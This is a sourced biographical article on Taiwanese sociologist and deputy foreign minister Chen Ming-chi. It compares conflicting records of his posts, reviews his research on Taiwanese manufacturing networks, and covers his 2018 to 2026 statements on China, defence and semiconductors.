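# Chen Ming-chi: from sociologist to Taiwanese security official and diplomat

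## Posts and dates: what the official and press records establish

Chen Ming-chi (陳明祺) is a Taiwanese sociologist who has been a deputy foreign minister of Taiwan since February 2025. He specialises in economic sociology, the study of how social ties, organisations and institutions shape economic activity, and taught at National Tsing Hua University until 2018. That year he joined the government as a deputy minister of the Mainland Affairs Council. He later advised Taiwan's National Security Council and ran the Institute for National Defense and Security Research before moving into diplomacy. His name is easy to confuse with that of Chen Ming-tong (陳明通), who headed the Mainland Affairs Council from 2018 to 2021 and was Chen Ming-chi's superior for the first part of his time there.

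The Mainland Affairs Council (MAC) is the cabinet body that plans and coordinates Taiwan's policy towards China, Hong Kong and Macau. A separate organisation, the Straits Exchange Foundation, handles practical dealings across the Taiwan Strait. The National Security Council (NSC) is outside the cabinet and answers to the president, whom it advises on national security. The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) is a government-funded think tank that studies defence and security. Its leader's title is chief executive, though some sources write "director".

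Chen served at the MAC and joined INDSR under President Tsai Ing-wen, who held office from May 2016 to May 2024. He took the foreign ministry post under her successor, Lai Ching-te. His NSC work is harder to place because the sources give different dates for it.

The Taipei Times' *Deputy foreign minister to be Dutch representative* (6 January 2025) is the fullest press account of Chen's career, published when he was about to move to the foreign ministry. An undated CV sheet from his time at the NSC, *Ming-Chi Chen*, lists his posts without dates. Wikipedia's *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)*, in a copy from March 2026, has the most detail on his university years but omits both the NSC and INDSR, leaving a gap of two years and eight months between the MAC and the foreign ministry.

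| Dates | Post | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2002 | Assistant professor of sociology, National Taipei University | *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* |
| February 2005 to June 2018 | Institute of Sociology, National Tsing Hua University | *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* |
| August 2016 to June 2018 | Head of that institute | Taipei Times |
| July 2018 to June 2022 | Deputy minister, MAC | Taipei Times |
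| Dates unknown | Adviser, NSC | None |
| From July 2023, end unknown | Chief executive, INDSR | Taipei Times |
| From 20 February 2025 | Deputy foreign minister | *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* |

### Degrees and university posts

Chen has a bachelor's degree in sociology from National Taiwan University and a master's and a doctorate in the same subject from Yale. The *Ming-Chi Chen* sheet lists only those three degrees. Wikipedia's *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* dates them to 1988, 1998 and 2002 and names the sociologist Charles Perrow as supervisor of his doctoral thesis on Taiwan's bicycle industry.

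The Wikipedia article also credits Chen with a second doctorate in sociology, from the City University of New York, completed at the same time as the one from Yale. This is doubtful. Earning two doctorates in one subject from two universities in the same years would be very unusual, and the CV sheet that sets out his education lists only the one from Yale. *New Mainland Affairs Council deputy ministers named* (2018), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) on Chen's entry into government, also lists a Yale doctorate and nothing from New York. Wikipedia's footnotes for the claim link to an online directory entry for Tsing Hua staff and a page of Tsing Hua's Institute of Sociology. A Wikipedia editor may have mistaken a period of study or a visit in New York recorded there for a degree, but this is a guess. Until the City University or Tsing Hua confirms the second doctorate, it is safest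 to say that Chen has one, from Yale.

The sources also differ, less significantly, on his academic rank. According to Wikipedia's *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)*, Chen "became a professor" in three departments at Tsing Hua. The Taipei Times, CNA and the CV sheet all call him an associate professor, and CNA and the CV sheet give that rank for the end of his time there, so "professor" looks like loose wording. The same sources variously translate the title of his last university post as director, chairman and chairperson of the Institute of Sociology.

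Chen joined the sociology department in 2005. Wikipedia also places him in the Institute of Technology Management from February 2006 and in the Institute of Service Science from February 2008, both until June 2018. If that is right, he was formally attached to a technology department twelve years before he entered government. However, neither affiliation appears in the press accounts or the CV sheet, and such an affiliation can mean anything from one shared course to a full teaching load.

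### The Mainland Affairs Council, 2018 to 2022

The MAC announced Chen's appointment on Friday 22 June 2018. Focus Taiwan, CNA's English-language service, reported it the same day in *New Mainland Affairs Council deputy ministers named* (2018). Chen told CNA that he would step down as head of the institute the following week, which fits the June 2018 end date in the Taipei Times.

Chen started in July 2018, but the record does not establish the exact day. The CNA report gives Monday, 2 July, but in a sentence about the other new deputy minister, Lee Li-chen, who was already the council's chief secretary. Chen may well have started the same day. The Taipei Times gives only the month.

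Chen and Lee filled two vacancies. Chang Tien-chin had left in May 2018 for the Transitional Justice Commission, which dealt with abuses from Taiwan's authoritarian period. Lin Cheng-yi had left the same month to become chief executive of what CNA called the "Institute for National Security Studies", almost certainly INDSR, which opened that May with Lin at its head. When Chen took over INDSR five years later, another MAC deputy minister had already made the same move, so Chen's move to a defence institute is weaker evidence of a personal change of subject.

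CNA's notice, published when Chen left academia, listed his research interests as economic sociology and Taiwanese businesses overseas. It did not mention defence or technology.

### The National Security Council: which title, and when

Of the two sources that mention Chen's NSC work, the Taipei Times calls him an "adviser" and the *Ming-Chi Chen* sheet lists him as "Senior Adviser". Neither gives his title as deputy secretary-general, a higher post in the council's leadership, and no official record found so far does.

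The career of another official, Hsu Szu-chien, shows that deputy secretary-general of the NSC and adviser to it are separate posts. Hsu was deputy secretary-general from 2020 to 2025 and afterwards an "advisor", according to Focus Taiwan's *President appoints Hsu Szu-chien as vice defense minister* (2025). The Warsaw Security Forum's speaker profile *Szu-chien Hsu* calls the later job "Senior Advisor" and dates its start to September 2025. The Chinese title is 諮詢委員, literally "advisory member", and translators add "senior" or leave it off. The two versions of Chen's title therefore do not indicate a promotion, and "NSC adviser" is the right description.

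Sources differ on when Chen held the NSC post. The Taipei Times reports that he was an adviser there before he became chief executive of INDSR in July 2023. That could fit between his departure from the MAC in June 2022 and his INDSR appointment, a period for which no other post is recorded. The *Ming-Chi Chen* sheet suggests that he joined the NSC after INDSR. It gives the NSC under his name as his current employer and lists INDSR under professional experience, along with Tsing Hua and the MAC.

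The sheet is undated, but a copy existed by April 2024. It mentions INDSR, which Chen took over in July 2023, so it is very unlikely to be earlier than that. If it is accurate, Chen was at the NSC at some point in the roughly nine months between those dates, while Tsai was still president, and he led INDSR only briefly.

Both sources could be right if Chen advised the NSC twice, once between the MAC and INDSR and again after INDSR. This is the simplest reading because it requires no mistake in either source, but no notice of either NSC appointment has been found. The Taipei Times may instead have reversed the order, in which case Chen advised the NSC only once, after INDSR, and what he did between June 2022 and July 2023 is unknown. He may also have kept the INDSR job while advising the council, since a heading such as "professional experience" can include a current job. This seems the least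 likely of the three explanations because the other posts under the heading had all ended.

The way the Taipei Times described Chen slightly supports the view that he had left INDSR well before 2025. The newspaper introduced him as a former deputy head of the MAC, a job he had given up two and a half years earlier, and used the same description under a photograph taken on 9 November 2024. If he had still been running INDSR, that would have been the obvious way to introduce him. But newspapers choose titles that readers will recognise, so this is weak evidence. The date he left INDSR is unknown, as are the dates his NSC work began and ended, so these records don't show whether he also advised the council under Lai.

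The uncertainty is awkward because a turn towards economic security (protecting an economy's supply chains, technology and trade from coercion, theft and disruption) would matter most for policy during Chen's time at the NSC. Neither source records what he advised on. The closest clue is the list of expertise on the *Ming-Chi Chen* sheet, which includes relations between the United States, China and Taiwan, the technology industry, security strategy, Taiwanese business networks around the world, and social and economic change in China. The list is longer than the two research interests in CNA's 2018 notice, and it adds security and technology. But it is a CV description, which people write to suit the post they hold, and it contains no record of work done.

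### The Institute for National Defense and Security Research

Chen became chief executive of INDSR in July 2023, according to the Taipei Times. The eleven articles that the institute's fortnightly bulletin, *國防安全雙週報*, published on 7 July give an idea of the work he took over (黃, 翟 and colleagues, 2023). Several covered conventional military subjects, such as US arms sales procedures, the US Space Command and joint air patrols by China and Russia. Others covered US-China rivalry over undersea cables, the European Union's economic security strategy, and whether China could soon overcome its shortage of semiconductor engineers.

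The institute was therefore already studying economic security when Chen arrived, and its researchers must have written most or all of that issue before he could have influenced it. The INDSR post put him in charge of people who worked on chips and supply chains, but the appointment alone does not show how far he took up those subjects himself.

### The foreign ministry, from 2025

In January 2025, unnamed sources told the Taipei Times that Chen would move into diplomacy, succeeding Tien Chung-kwang, a diplomat for four decades who was leaving to represent Taiwan in the Netherlands. Premier Cho Jung-tai had approved both moves, but the sources gave no starting dates. Wikipedia's *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* adds that Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung had invited Chen to take the job.

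The report gives semiconductors as a reason for sending Tien to the Netherlands, where Lin wanted closer cooperation on chips, but not as a reason for choosing Chen. For Chen, the source cited experience in international strategic studies and China affairs, and said it would be useful while the United States and China remained at odds. This is the only stated reason on record for choosing him, and it does not involve technology. It comes from one anonymous person, so it is weak evidence of what Lin or the premier had in mind.

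The starting date of 20 February 2025 comes only from the Wikipedia article. The article cites a Focus Taiwan report published on 5 January, more than six weeks earlier, so the report cannot confirm that Chen took office that day. It is reasonable to accept the date because it fits everything else known about the handover and there is no competing date, but it is less well supported than the months given for the MAC and INDSR.

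Chinese-language reports give Chen's title as 政務次長, political deputy minister. "Political" means that the government fills the post by appointment, unlike the top rank of the career service, so a sociologist with no diplomatic career could replace someone like Tien.

Chen was still in office in the autumn of 2026. He travelled to Paraguay as deputy minister in June (Focus Taiwan, *MOFA No. 2 Chen inspects AI data center site in Paraguay*, 2026). On 13 October, before a session of Taiwan's legislature, he spoke to reporters about Chinese sanctions on ministers from Paraguay and Belize (金, *中國跨境鎮壓伸向台灣友邦 陳明祺嗆：難道要制裁全世界？*, 2026). The latest dated evidence is from 6 November 2026, when he hosted a lunch in Lin's place for Belize's tourism minister, Anthony Mahler (報新聞, *陳明祺午宴貝里斯部長馬勒訪團 台貝37年邦誼盼深化觀光合作*, 2026). No report of a resignation or a successor has surfaced since then, so Chen very probably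 still holds the post in December 2026.

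## Research on Taiwanese manufacturers and their networks

Chen's doctoral thesis, *Industrial District and Social Capital in Taiwan's Economic Development*, was on the bicycle industry. He wrote it under Perrow, a specialist in organisations. An industrial district is a local cluster of specialised firms that trade with one another. In such districts, economic sociologists use "social capital" to mean the trust and personal ties that make it easier for firms to cooperate.

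The title given in *Chen Ming-chi (diplomat)* suggests that Chen studied how much ties among manufacturers contributed to Taiwan's growth. None of the accounts of his career includes his answer, method or evidence. Other researchers have studied the same industry closely, and their work shows why a sociologist would choose it.

Hsieh Fei-yu (謝斐宇, 2024), a sociologist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, counts more than 900 producers in the bicycle industry, most of them in Taichung and Changhua in central Taiwan. Only two, the assemblers Giant and Merida, are well known. Manufacturers often told Hsieh that they could get every part of a bicycle within 60 kilometres. Many Taiwanese companies moved assembly to China, yet Taiwan still exported about US$1.12 billion worth of bicycles in 2020. Hsieh argues that if Taiwan had followed Japan's path, the industry would have moved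 abroad or declined.

Taiwan's bicycle industry also fit poorly with the usual account of how poorer countries catch up, in which the government and large companies lead together, as in South Korea. In a research statement, Hsieh presents the industry as evidence for another route, through competing small and medium-sized firms.

### How an order passes through the network

Suppose a foreign brand orders 10,000 bicycles from an assembler in Taichung. The assembler buys many of the components from other firms, with frames coming from one and wheels from another. A parts maker may in turn send out a single operation, such as plating, to a specialist workshop. The assembler then puts the bicycles together and ships them.

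*Inter-firm Networks and Industrial Development in the Global Manufacturing System* (1998) describes one way Taiwanese manufacturers cope with more work than they can handle. A firm passes part of an order to another producer, which does the same in return when it has too much work.

A contract can fix the price and delivery date of a batch of wheels, but it is much harder to write one for the returned favour, because neither firm knows when the next surplus order will arrive or how large it will be. The second firm has to trust the first to reciprocate, and the first has to trust the second not to steal its customer. If both expect to go on working in the same district, where other firms soon hear about bad behaviour, they have good reason to keep their side of the bargain. This lowers their transaction costs, which are the time and money they spend on finding partners, negotiating with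 them and checking up on them.

A single large company could avoid the problem by making every part itself, but it would have to pay for idle machines and staff whenever orders fell, and its engineers' knowledge would tend to stay inside the company. Hsieh compared the Taiwanese and South Korean bicycle industries on this point. In Taiwan, ties between firms of roughly equal standing helped skills spread from one sector to another. Hierarchical networks instead led to what Hsieh calls "captive development", in which the gains stay within one organisation. *Learning by Manufacturing Parts*, another case study of Taiwan's bicycle industry, also credits parts makers, not the leading firms, with the technical breakthroughs.

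It is less clear how much of this depends on trust. *Technological innovations and industry clustering in the bicycle industry in Taiwan* (Yu-Shan Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2009) also found that clustering reduced transaction costs, but linked the better cooperation between manufacturers and their partners to standardised, modular components. If any supplier's hub fits any maker's wheel, an assembler can change suppliers easily and has less need to trust any one of them. Some of the benefit that a sociologist might attribute to social capital could therefore come from engineering standards.

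Large companies organised some of the cooperation deliberately, so not all the ties come from long acquaintance between neighbours. *Research snapshot 47*, from the New Zealand Asia Institute, reports interviews with 25 people from small firms, larger firms, and industry and research bodies at a bicycle trade show in Taipei. Multinationals had built associations such as the "A-Team", whose 20 members pooled knowledge, and firms had formed other links at international trade shows. People who attend trade shows are probably better connected than the rest of the industry, so the interviews may exaggerate how dense the links are.

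### Taiwanese factories in China

Before the US-China trade war began in 2018, many Taiwanese companies relied on what Hsieh calls triangular production. They took orders in Taiwan, sent parts to China for assembly and exported the finished goods from there. A 25 per cent US tariff on Chinese goods then pushed many of them to move production, and some, including Giant, brought part of it back to Taiwan.

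Chen's article *Fortress in the Air* (2012), in *Issues & Studies*, is about how Taiwanese-owned export factories in China organised their business. Chen argued that a factory had to cope with two environments at once. The institutional environment consisted of the rules and practices of an economy still moving away from central planning. The technical environment was the chain of firms that connected the factory to customers overseas. He therefore thought existing explanations of foreign investment in China were each too narrow, since they concentrated on economic, legal or cultural conditions inside the country.

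The "fortress in the air" is Chen's model of how factories responded to both. He presents it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that researchers can compare with real cases. Chen examines how Taiwanese-owned factories organise themselves internally, their relations with other firms, and their relations with parties other than firms. He then considers what this arrangement meant for development in China's coastal regions. The image suggests a business that is well defended and closely connected to foreign markets but has weak local ties.

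An earlier survey, *Trans-Strait New Social Research*, which Chen Ming-chi wrote with Jieh-min Wu and Chih-jou Jay Chen in about 2008, describes the strategy more concretely. It covers the small, labour-intensive exporters that moved to China between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Officials there often sought payments or favours from businesses. In response, many Taiwanese owners formed flexible partnerships with local governments or agreed to arrangements in which the owner on paper was not the real owner. These protected them from some of the demands and brought them preferential treatment. The survey calls this strategy a "fortress in the air" and cites earlier work by Chen Ming-chi, so he had been developing the idea for several years before the 2012 article.

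No published criticism of the article has surfaced, but the survey suggests a limit to the model. Wu and colleagues write that from the mid-1990s, high-technology contract manufacturers moved into the Yangtze delta, and more of their managers brought their families, bought homes and sent their children to school there. Taiwanese firms also bought more from local suppliers. A fortress in the air is a good description of a small exporter that wants to keep local officials at a distance, but it seems to fit less well when a company's suppliers and staff have settled around it. Wu and colleagues add, however, that many Taiwanese businesses still used the older kind of partnership.

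*信任的邊界* ("The Boundaries of Trust", 2005), a master's thesis that Chen supervised, raises a similar doubt about closed networks. For it, 邱雋弘 studied Taiwanese bicycle makers in China through interviews and observation in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. The firms were used to moving abroad with their suppliers, and years of working together had created trust and similar standards of quality. But pressure on export prices forced them to look for cheaper parts, which gave Chinese-owned suppliers a chance to enter the network. The thesis concludes that good personal relations were necessary for doing business, but that a supplier also had to satisfy its customers on quality, price, delivery and service to stay in the network.

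This finding, which is the student's rather than Chen's, bears directly on the subject of Chen's doctorate. It suggests that social capital helps a firm get an order but matters much less once a competitor can make the same part more cheaply. 邱雋弘 also thought that Chinese suppliers, though still behind, could catch up.

### A case for studying society as well as the state

*Trans-Strait New Social Research* was mainly an argument about what Taiwanese scholars of China should study. It sorted journal articles, theses and government-funded research projects by subject and found very little on Taiwanese businesses. They were the subject of seven of 576 articles in *Mainland China Studies* between 1994 and 2005, and six of 624 articles on China in *Issues & Studies* between 1990 and 2005. Graduate students showed more interest, writing about Taiwanese businesses in 400 of the 3,132 theses counted,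 with the share rising to about a quarter by 2004 and 2005.

These counts probably understate the research. Wu and colleagues left out books and articles in foreign journals, and acknowledged not properly covering economics or geography. They also suggested that researchers studying Taiwanese businesses might prefer to publish in management and economics journals. The comparison between established scholars and students is still striking, because business ties across the strait had been growing for two decades.

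Wu and colleagues blamed part of the gap on politics. During the Cold War, Taiwan's government had treated the study of China as intelligence work on an enemy, and much of the later research still concentrated on the Chinese leadership, sovereignty and security. They wanted more research on the movement of capital and people, based on fieldwork rather than close reading of newspapers and broadcasts. They proposed ten topics, beginning with Taiwanese capital's role in creating a market society in China. They considered defence and sovereignty no less important than before, but thought scholars needed better ways to study them.

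About ten years before he joined the Mainland Affairs Council, Chen was arguing against an approach to China centred on the state and its security. The survey reports that Taiwanese firms' growing purchases in China helped local suppliers become more competitive, and that Chinese-owned manufacturers had become much better at exporting. Both findings would later matter to economic security. Wu and colleagues treated them as a change in economic relations that sociologists ought to explain, though a security official might see the loss of an industrial advantage to a rival.

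### Perrow's influence and the list of expertise

*Ming-Chi Chen*, the CV sheet from Chen's time at the National Security Council, lists his fields of study as economic sociology and "Organizations, Disasters, and Complex Organizations". The second field closely matches Perrow's work. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies, such as nuclear power, will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

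Chen's known publications are about how manufacturers organise themselves, and none is a study of disasters. The entry is better evidence of his training under Perrow than of a separate line of research, although its subject could be connected with supply chains, where the loss of one supplier can stop production far away.

Among the "Areas of Expertise" listed separately on the sheet, Taiwanese business networks and social and economic change in China continue his academic research. "US-China-Taiwan Strategic Interaction" has less basis in his publications. His survey with Wu and Chih-jou Jay Chen mentions relations among the three governments, but only as background to the movement of capital.

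The remaining words, "Technology Industry" and "Security Strategy", are on consecutive lines of the sheet. It is unclear whether they form one entry or two, since other entries also run over more than one line. Two entries would be broad subjects, but a single entry would describe a strategy for protecting the technology industry, which is very close to economic security.

Chen's work on bicycles would have partly prepared him for the technology industry. The book chapter *Taiwan's Industrial Districts and Economic Development* compares bicycles, machine tools, computer and communications hardware, and integrated circuits. The first three industries grew out of local production networks. The state created the chip industry because private investors were reluctant to do so, and the industry then drew on networks of Taiwanese technologists abroad. A specialist in ties between small manufacturers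 would therefore find computer hardware familiar, but would need to know much more about government investment and overseas engineers to understand chips.

The list is Chen's own description of himself, so it shows at most which subjects he wanted to be consulted about. An article or policy paper by him on semiconductors, export controls or supply-chain security would be much stronger evidence that he had changed subjects, but his known academic publications do not include one.

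## Speeches and interviews on China, defence and technology

Chen's first reported remarks as an official came in June 2018, when the Mainland Affairs Council announced his appointment. He acknowledged that the political atmosphere across the Taiwan Strait was sluggish, but told CNA that Taiwan need not lose its understanding of China as a result. He hoped to promote mutual assistance between the societies of Taiwan, China, Hong Kong and Macau.

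This resembled his argument as a researcher that contact between people and firms deserved as much attention as how governments behaved. It was also a natural thing for a new deputy minister at the MAC to say, so it is only modest evidence of his own views.

### The technology-protection laws of 2022

In 2021 Taiwan's government accused Beijing of economic warfare against the island's technology industry, the South China Morning Post reported in *Taiwan says China is stealing technology and poaching engineers from the island*. The legislature responded by amending two laws, and both sets of amendments became law on 8 June 2022.

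The amended National Security Act created the offences of economic espionage and of using trade secrets in "national core key technologies" outside Taiwan. 章忠信 (2023) explains in *保護？還是管制？* ("Protection or Control?") that these count as national security cases and go to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court. Offenders face up to 12 years in prison, according to Chung in *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*.

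The new offences took effect only in December 2023, after the government had decided which technologies to protect. The first list had 22 items in fields such as defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a guide for investors, notes that the government added ten more a year later, including chip design for AI.

The other law, which governs relations between people in Taiwan and mainland China, now restricts travel by people who work on core technologies with government funding above a set level. They need permission to enter mainland China and must report when they return, and the rule still covers them for three years after the work ends. The interior and justice ministries, the National Security Bureau, the MAC and other agencies concerned decide on applications, according to an explanatory note published by Taiwan's National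 Immigration Agency. Chen Yu-fu and Liu Tzu-hsuan reported from the committee stage, in *Amendments seek to curb China-backed infiltration*, that legislators also wanted to stop Chinese-funded companies from recruiting Taiwanese talent.

Chen Ming-chi's connection with these laws depends partly on where he was working in 2022. The Taipei Times reports that he was at the MAC until June of that year, which would make him a deputy minister there while the legislature was tightening the cross-strait law. But an INDSR profile from his time as the institute's chief executive lists him at the MAC from July 2018 to May 2020 and at the National Security Council (NSC) from July 2020 to June 2023. INDSR's dates are more likely to be right, since they come from his employer and lead directly into his appointment there in July 2023. If the *Ming-Chi Chen* CV sheet is also accurate, he returned to the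 NSC after INDSR.

Chen was therefore probably an NSC adviser when the laws passed. An adviser could well have worked on them, but no known source credits him with any part in either law. No public statement by him on technology leaks or the recruitment of engineers is known from his years at the MAC, the NSC or INDSR.

The government has continued to pursue the problem. In April 2026 the National Security Bureau reported that China was using indirect channels to recruit chip specialists and obtain controlled goods, according to The Decoder's *China actively targeting Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says* (2026). In July prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager at the chipmaker TSMC, also surnamed Chen, over an alleged attempt to leak core technology to China. Domino Theory's *Taiwan Issues First National Security Indictment for TSMC Leak to China* reported that this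 was the first use of the National Security Act against corporate espionage in the semiconductor industry. These actions and warnings came from other agencies and are not evidence of Chen Ming-chi's views.

### Halifax, November 2025

Chen's remarks are much easier to trace after he became deputy foreign minister. From 21 to 23 November 2025 he led a delegation to the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, an annual meeting of officials, legislators and security specialists from democracies. He spoke on an evening panel called "Artificial Advantages: China's Intelligent Approach". The other speakers were Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, and Christopher Porter, head of international security cooperation at Google Cloud, according to *Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs Chen Ming-chi attended the 2025 Halifax International*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of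 Foreign Affairs.

The title and the choice of Porter suggest that the panel discussed China's use of AI. If so, Chen's remarks there would be the most promising source for his views on AI, but no account of them has surfaced. His place on the panel is weak evidence of expertise in AI, because the forum has invited Taiwan every year since 2018 and he was leading Taiwan's delegation.

The ministry described his other conversations. Taiwan News reported that he discussed investment, supply-chain cooperation and democratic partnerships with legislators and other delegations. Taiwan Today's *Deputy Foreign Minister Chen attends Halifax International Security Forum in Canada* (2025) reports that he praised technological and economic cooperation between Taiwan and Canada in interviews with PBS News, the Canadian broadcaster CPAC and The Globe and Mail. Taiwan Today belongs to the foreign ministry,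 and its summary gives only the subjects he raised.

The PBS interview is more useful because the broadcaster published a transcript. Schifrin and Sagalyn's interview, *China cannot peacefully coexist with democracies, says Taiwan's deputy foreign minister*, aired on 25 November and covered the war in Ukraine, US policy and the military threat to Taiwan.

Chen said that Taiwan had to prepare for a "D-Day situation" and a "day-to-day situation". He agreed when the interviewer, Nick Schifrin, asked whether he meant invasion and pressure. The day-to-day pressure comes from Chinese aircraft and ships operating around Taiwan without starting a war.

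Chen took the daily pressure seriously because of its effect on morale. He argued that if Taiwan failed to meet challenges in the air and at sea, its people would lose confidence in their own defence. People who lose that confidence may be less willing to resist, so China could weaken Taiwan before an invasion or even without one.

The two threats call for different spending. Fighter jets and large patrol ships can shadow Chinese forces every day, but they would be obvious targets at the start of a war. Mobile missiles, sea mines and small drones are better for stopping a landing but of little use for escorting aircraft away from Taiwan. In the broadcast, Chen called for investment but did not explain how he would divide the money.

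Asked about President Donald Trump's statement that Xi Jinping had promised not to invade Taiwan during Trump's term, Chen replied that Taiwan did not base its defence on "any empty promise". He wanted Taiwan to strengthen its own forces and work with partners, since it was better to deter an aggressor before a war than in the middle of a long one. He added that support from any democracy mattered, and that Japan's would be very important if China invaded or blockaded the island.

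#### Security ties and trade disputes

Schifrin asked whether Trump was sacrificing support for Taiwan in the hope of a deal with Beijing. "Not at all," Chen answered. He called security relations with the United States "very solid" and treated trade as a separate issue, on which Trump was a tough negotiator and Taiwan's president had to protect Taiwan's interests.

Some evidence supported this separation. The US had approved about US$1 billion in air defence systems and aircraft parts for Taiwan that month, even though it had a 20 per cent tariff on Taiwanese exports and was threatening another on semiconductors. But Schifrin pointed out that Washington had recently downgraded defence talks. It was also selling Taiwan new equipment instead of sending weapons from its own stocks, which would have been faster.

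A Taiwanese diplomat also has good reason to keep trade and security apart in public. Linking them would have invited the US to ask for trade concessions in return for protection. Chen's answer is therefore better evidence of how Taiwan wanted to negotiate than of how the White House made decisions.

#### Coexistence with democracies

At the end, after warning against believing Chinese Communist Party (CCP) propaganda, Chen said, "They just cannot peacefully coexist with democracies." He described the conflict as a competition between democracy and authoritarianism.

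Chen's 2025 remarks differ sharply from those he made in 2018, but they do not strictly contradict them. In 2018 he spoke about four societies helping one another, and in 2025 he spoke about the party that governs one of them. Someone can want closer ties with Chinese people while believing their government is a threat. But the party controls much of the contact Chen once hoped to encourage, so his later view leaves less room for that hope. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, which may have influenced him, although he did not mention it to PBS. His audience had also changed, from Taiwanese readers of a notice about a new official to Americans whose support Taiwan needed.

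The claim is too strong if taken literally, because China trades and has diplomatic relations with most of the world's democracies. A narrower version, that the CCP will not accept a self-governing democracy on territory it claims, is easier to defend. Chen came close to this version when he cited Chinese behaviour in the Taiwan Strait, the East China Sea and the South China Sea, where Beijing has territorial claims.

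Beijing rejects even the narrower version, since it regards Taiwan as a breakaway province, not a separate country with which it has to coexist. China's Taiwan Affairs Office also disagrees about the source of the danger. At a press conference on 10 December, a reporter asked the office about US demands for Taiwanese investment and the possible relocation of the island's chip supply chain. The office accused President Lai Ching-te's government of a "servile pro-U.S. stance" and of selling out Taiwan's interests, according to the translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*.

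The complaint about US pressure had some basis, since Taipei had itself rejected US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's proposal to split chip production equally between the two countries. But a trade dispute with Washington is not evidence that Beijing would leave Taiwan's democracy alone, so the office did little to rebut Chen's argument.

### Chips, summits and the Taiwan Strait, 2026

Taiwan has more than one deputy foreign minister, and headlines often leave out the name. François Wu, not Chen, was the deputy minister who promised in a December 2025 interview to try to keep the most advanced chip technology in Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times, Wu also said that Taiwan lacked the land, water and energy for all the factories needed to meet world demand for chips.

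Chen responded to a question of where Taiwanese chips should be made on 16 May 2026, before a seminar in Taipei on relations between the US, China and Taiwan. Trump had just returned to Washington from talks with Xi and had said he hoped all Taiwanese chips would be made in the United States. Wu Shuwei of CNA reported in *Foreign Ministry* (2026) that Chen pointed to a Taiwan-US investment memorandum that dealt with related questions. Chen thought the most important consideration was what manufacturers themselves needed from a worldwide network of factories. He noted that Taiwan's resources were limited and considered TSMC's expansion abroad very reasonable.

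This is Chen's clearest known statement about the semiconductor industry. He treated the location of factories mainly as a business decision, which fits his background in studying Taiwanese manufacturers overseas. His answer is compatible with François Wu's, because a company can build factories abroad and still keep its best technology at home. Chen neither accepted nor rejected Trump's wish to move all production, at least in the CNA report. He also avoided the main security argument against moving it all, the "silicon shield", which is the idea that Taiwan's importance to the chip supply discourages a Chinese attack and gives the US a reason to help.

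Trade and security were harder to keep apart in the same press interview, where journalists asked about both chips and a reported US$14 billion arms sale. Trump had said he would decide on the sale personally within days. Chen declined to comment on it but insisted that consistent US policy was to support Taiwan's defence. On Trump's remark that he did not want Taiwan to move towards independence, Chen repeated the government's position that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, was already sovereign and that only its 23 million people could decide its future.

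He was similarly confident about Washington in an interview with The Wall Street Journal that year, according to a Taiwan News summary based on a foreign ministry account. Chen said the US was toning down its rhetoric but strengthening its actions, to avoid raising tensions while continuing to give Taiwan practical support. He also thought the First Island Chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, was turning from a geographical idea into a framework for security cooperation.

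A weakness of the theory is that if strong support can come with quiet words, a softer tone from Washington no longer counts as a warning. Only actions such as arms deliveries can then show whether support is falling and whether Chen's confidence is justified.

On 15 July, US time, Chen spoke to CNN during a visit to the United States, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *美媒專訪 外交部次長陳明祺談中共威脅升高* (2026). He repeated that China threatened Taiwan every day as well as with invasion, citing military drills and coast guard operations east of the island. He also told CNN's Jim Sciutto that closing the Taiwan Strait would seriously affect global trade as well as security. He had not mentioned the economic effect in the PBS broadcast. Taiwan News also reported his commitment to weapons and tactics designed to counter a larger force, which partly answers the spending question he had left open in Halifax.

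After Xi's visit to the White House, Chen said that Taiwan had confirmed, through official US statements and unofficial diplomatic channels, that American policy had not changed. Beijing had been pressing Washington to oppose Taiwanese independence explicitly. *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported his remarks on 27 September under a headline that called him the "deputy foreign minister", and Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition named him the next day. The US ambassador to China had already said publicly that the policy was unchanged, according to *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Chen added that Taiwan had received private confirmation, which outsiders cannot check.

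### Economic arguments in the autumn of 2026

Chen spoke more about industry that autumn. On 4 September he received a group of Japanese scholars, led by Yasuhiro Matsuda of the University of Tokyo, who study Taiwan and cross-strait relations. According to the ministry's account, carried by 報新聞, he said Taiwan and Japan would continue to cooperate on semiconductors, drones, industry and economic security. He also said the 17 strategic fields chosen by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, fit well with the industries that Taiwan's government wanted to promote.

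This is the only known occasion on which Chen referred to economic security by name. But he was standing in for Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung, and lists of this kind usually come from a ministry's agenda, so it shows that the subject was part of his job but little about his own reasoning.

At the same meeting he accused China of "weaponising" administrative procedures and flight information regions, the areas of airspace where a designated authority provides air traffic services. He meant that Beijing was using both to restrict Taiwan's diplomacy.

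On 30 September he met leaders of the World Taiwanese Chambers of Commerce, whose members include more than 40,000 businesses. He thanked them for supporting a government programme that takes Taiwanese industries and their supply chains into friendly countries, according to 報新聞's *外交部政務次長陳明祺歡迎「世界台灣商會聯合總會」第33屆總會長溫嵐珠及重要幹部蒞部拜會* (2026). He also praised overseas businesspeople for creating jobs and staying on good terms with local governments, which he considered an important help to Taiwan's diplomacy.

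As a sociologist, Chen had studied how Taiwanese factory owners in China used good relations with officials to protect themselves. He now valued the same kind of relations for what they could do for the state.

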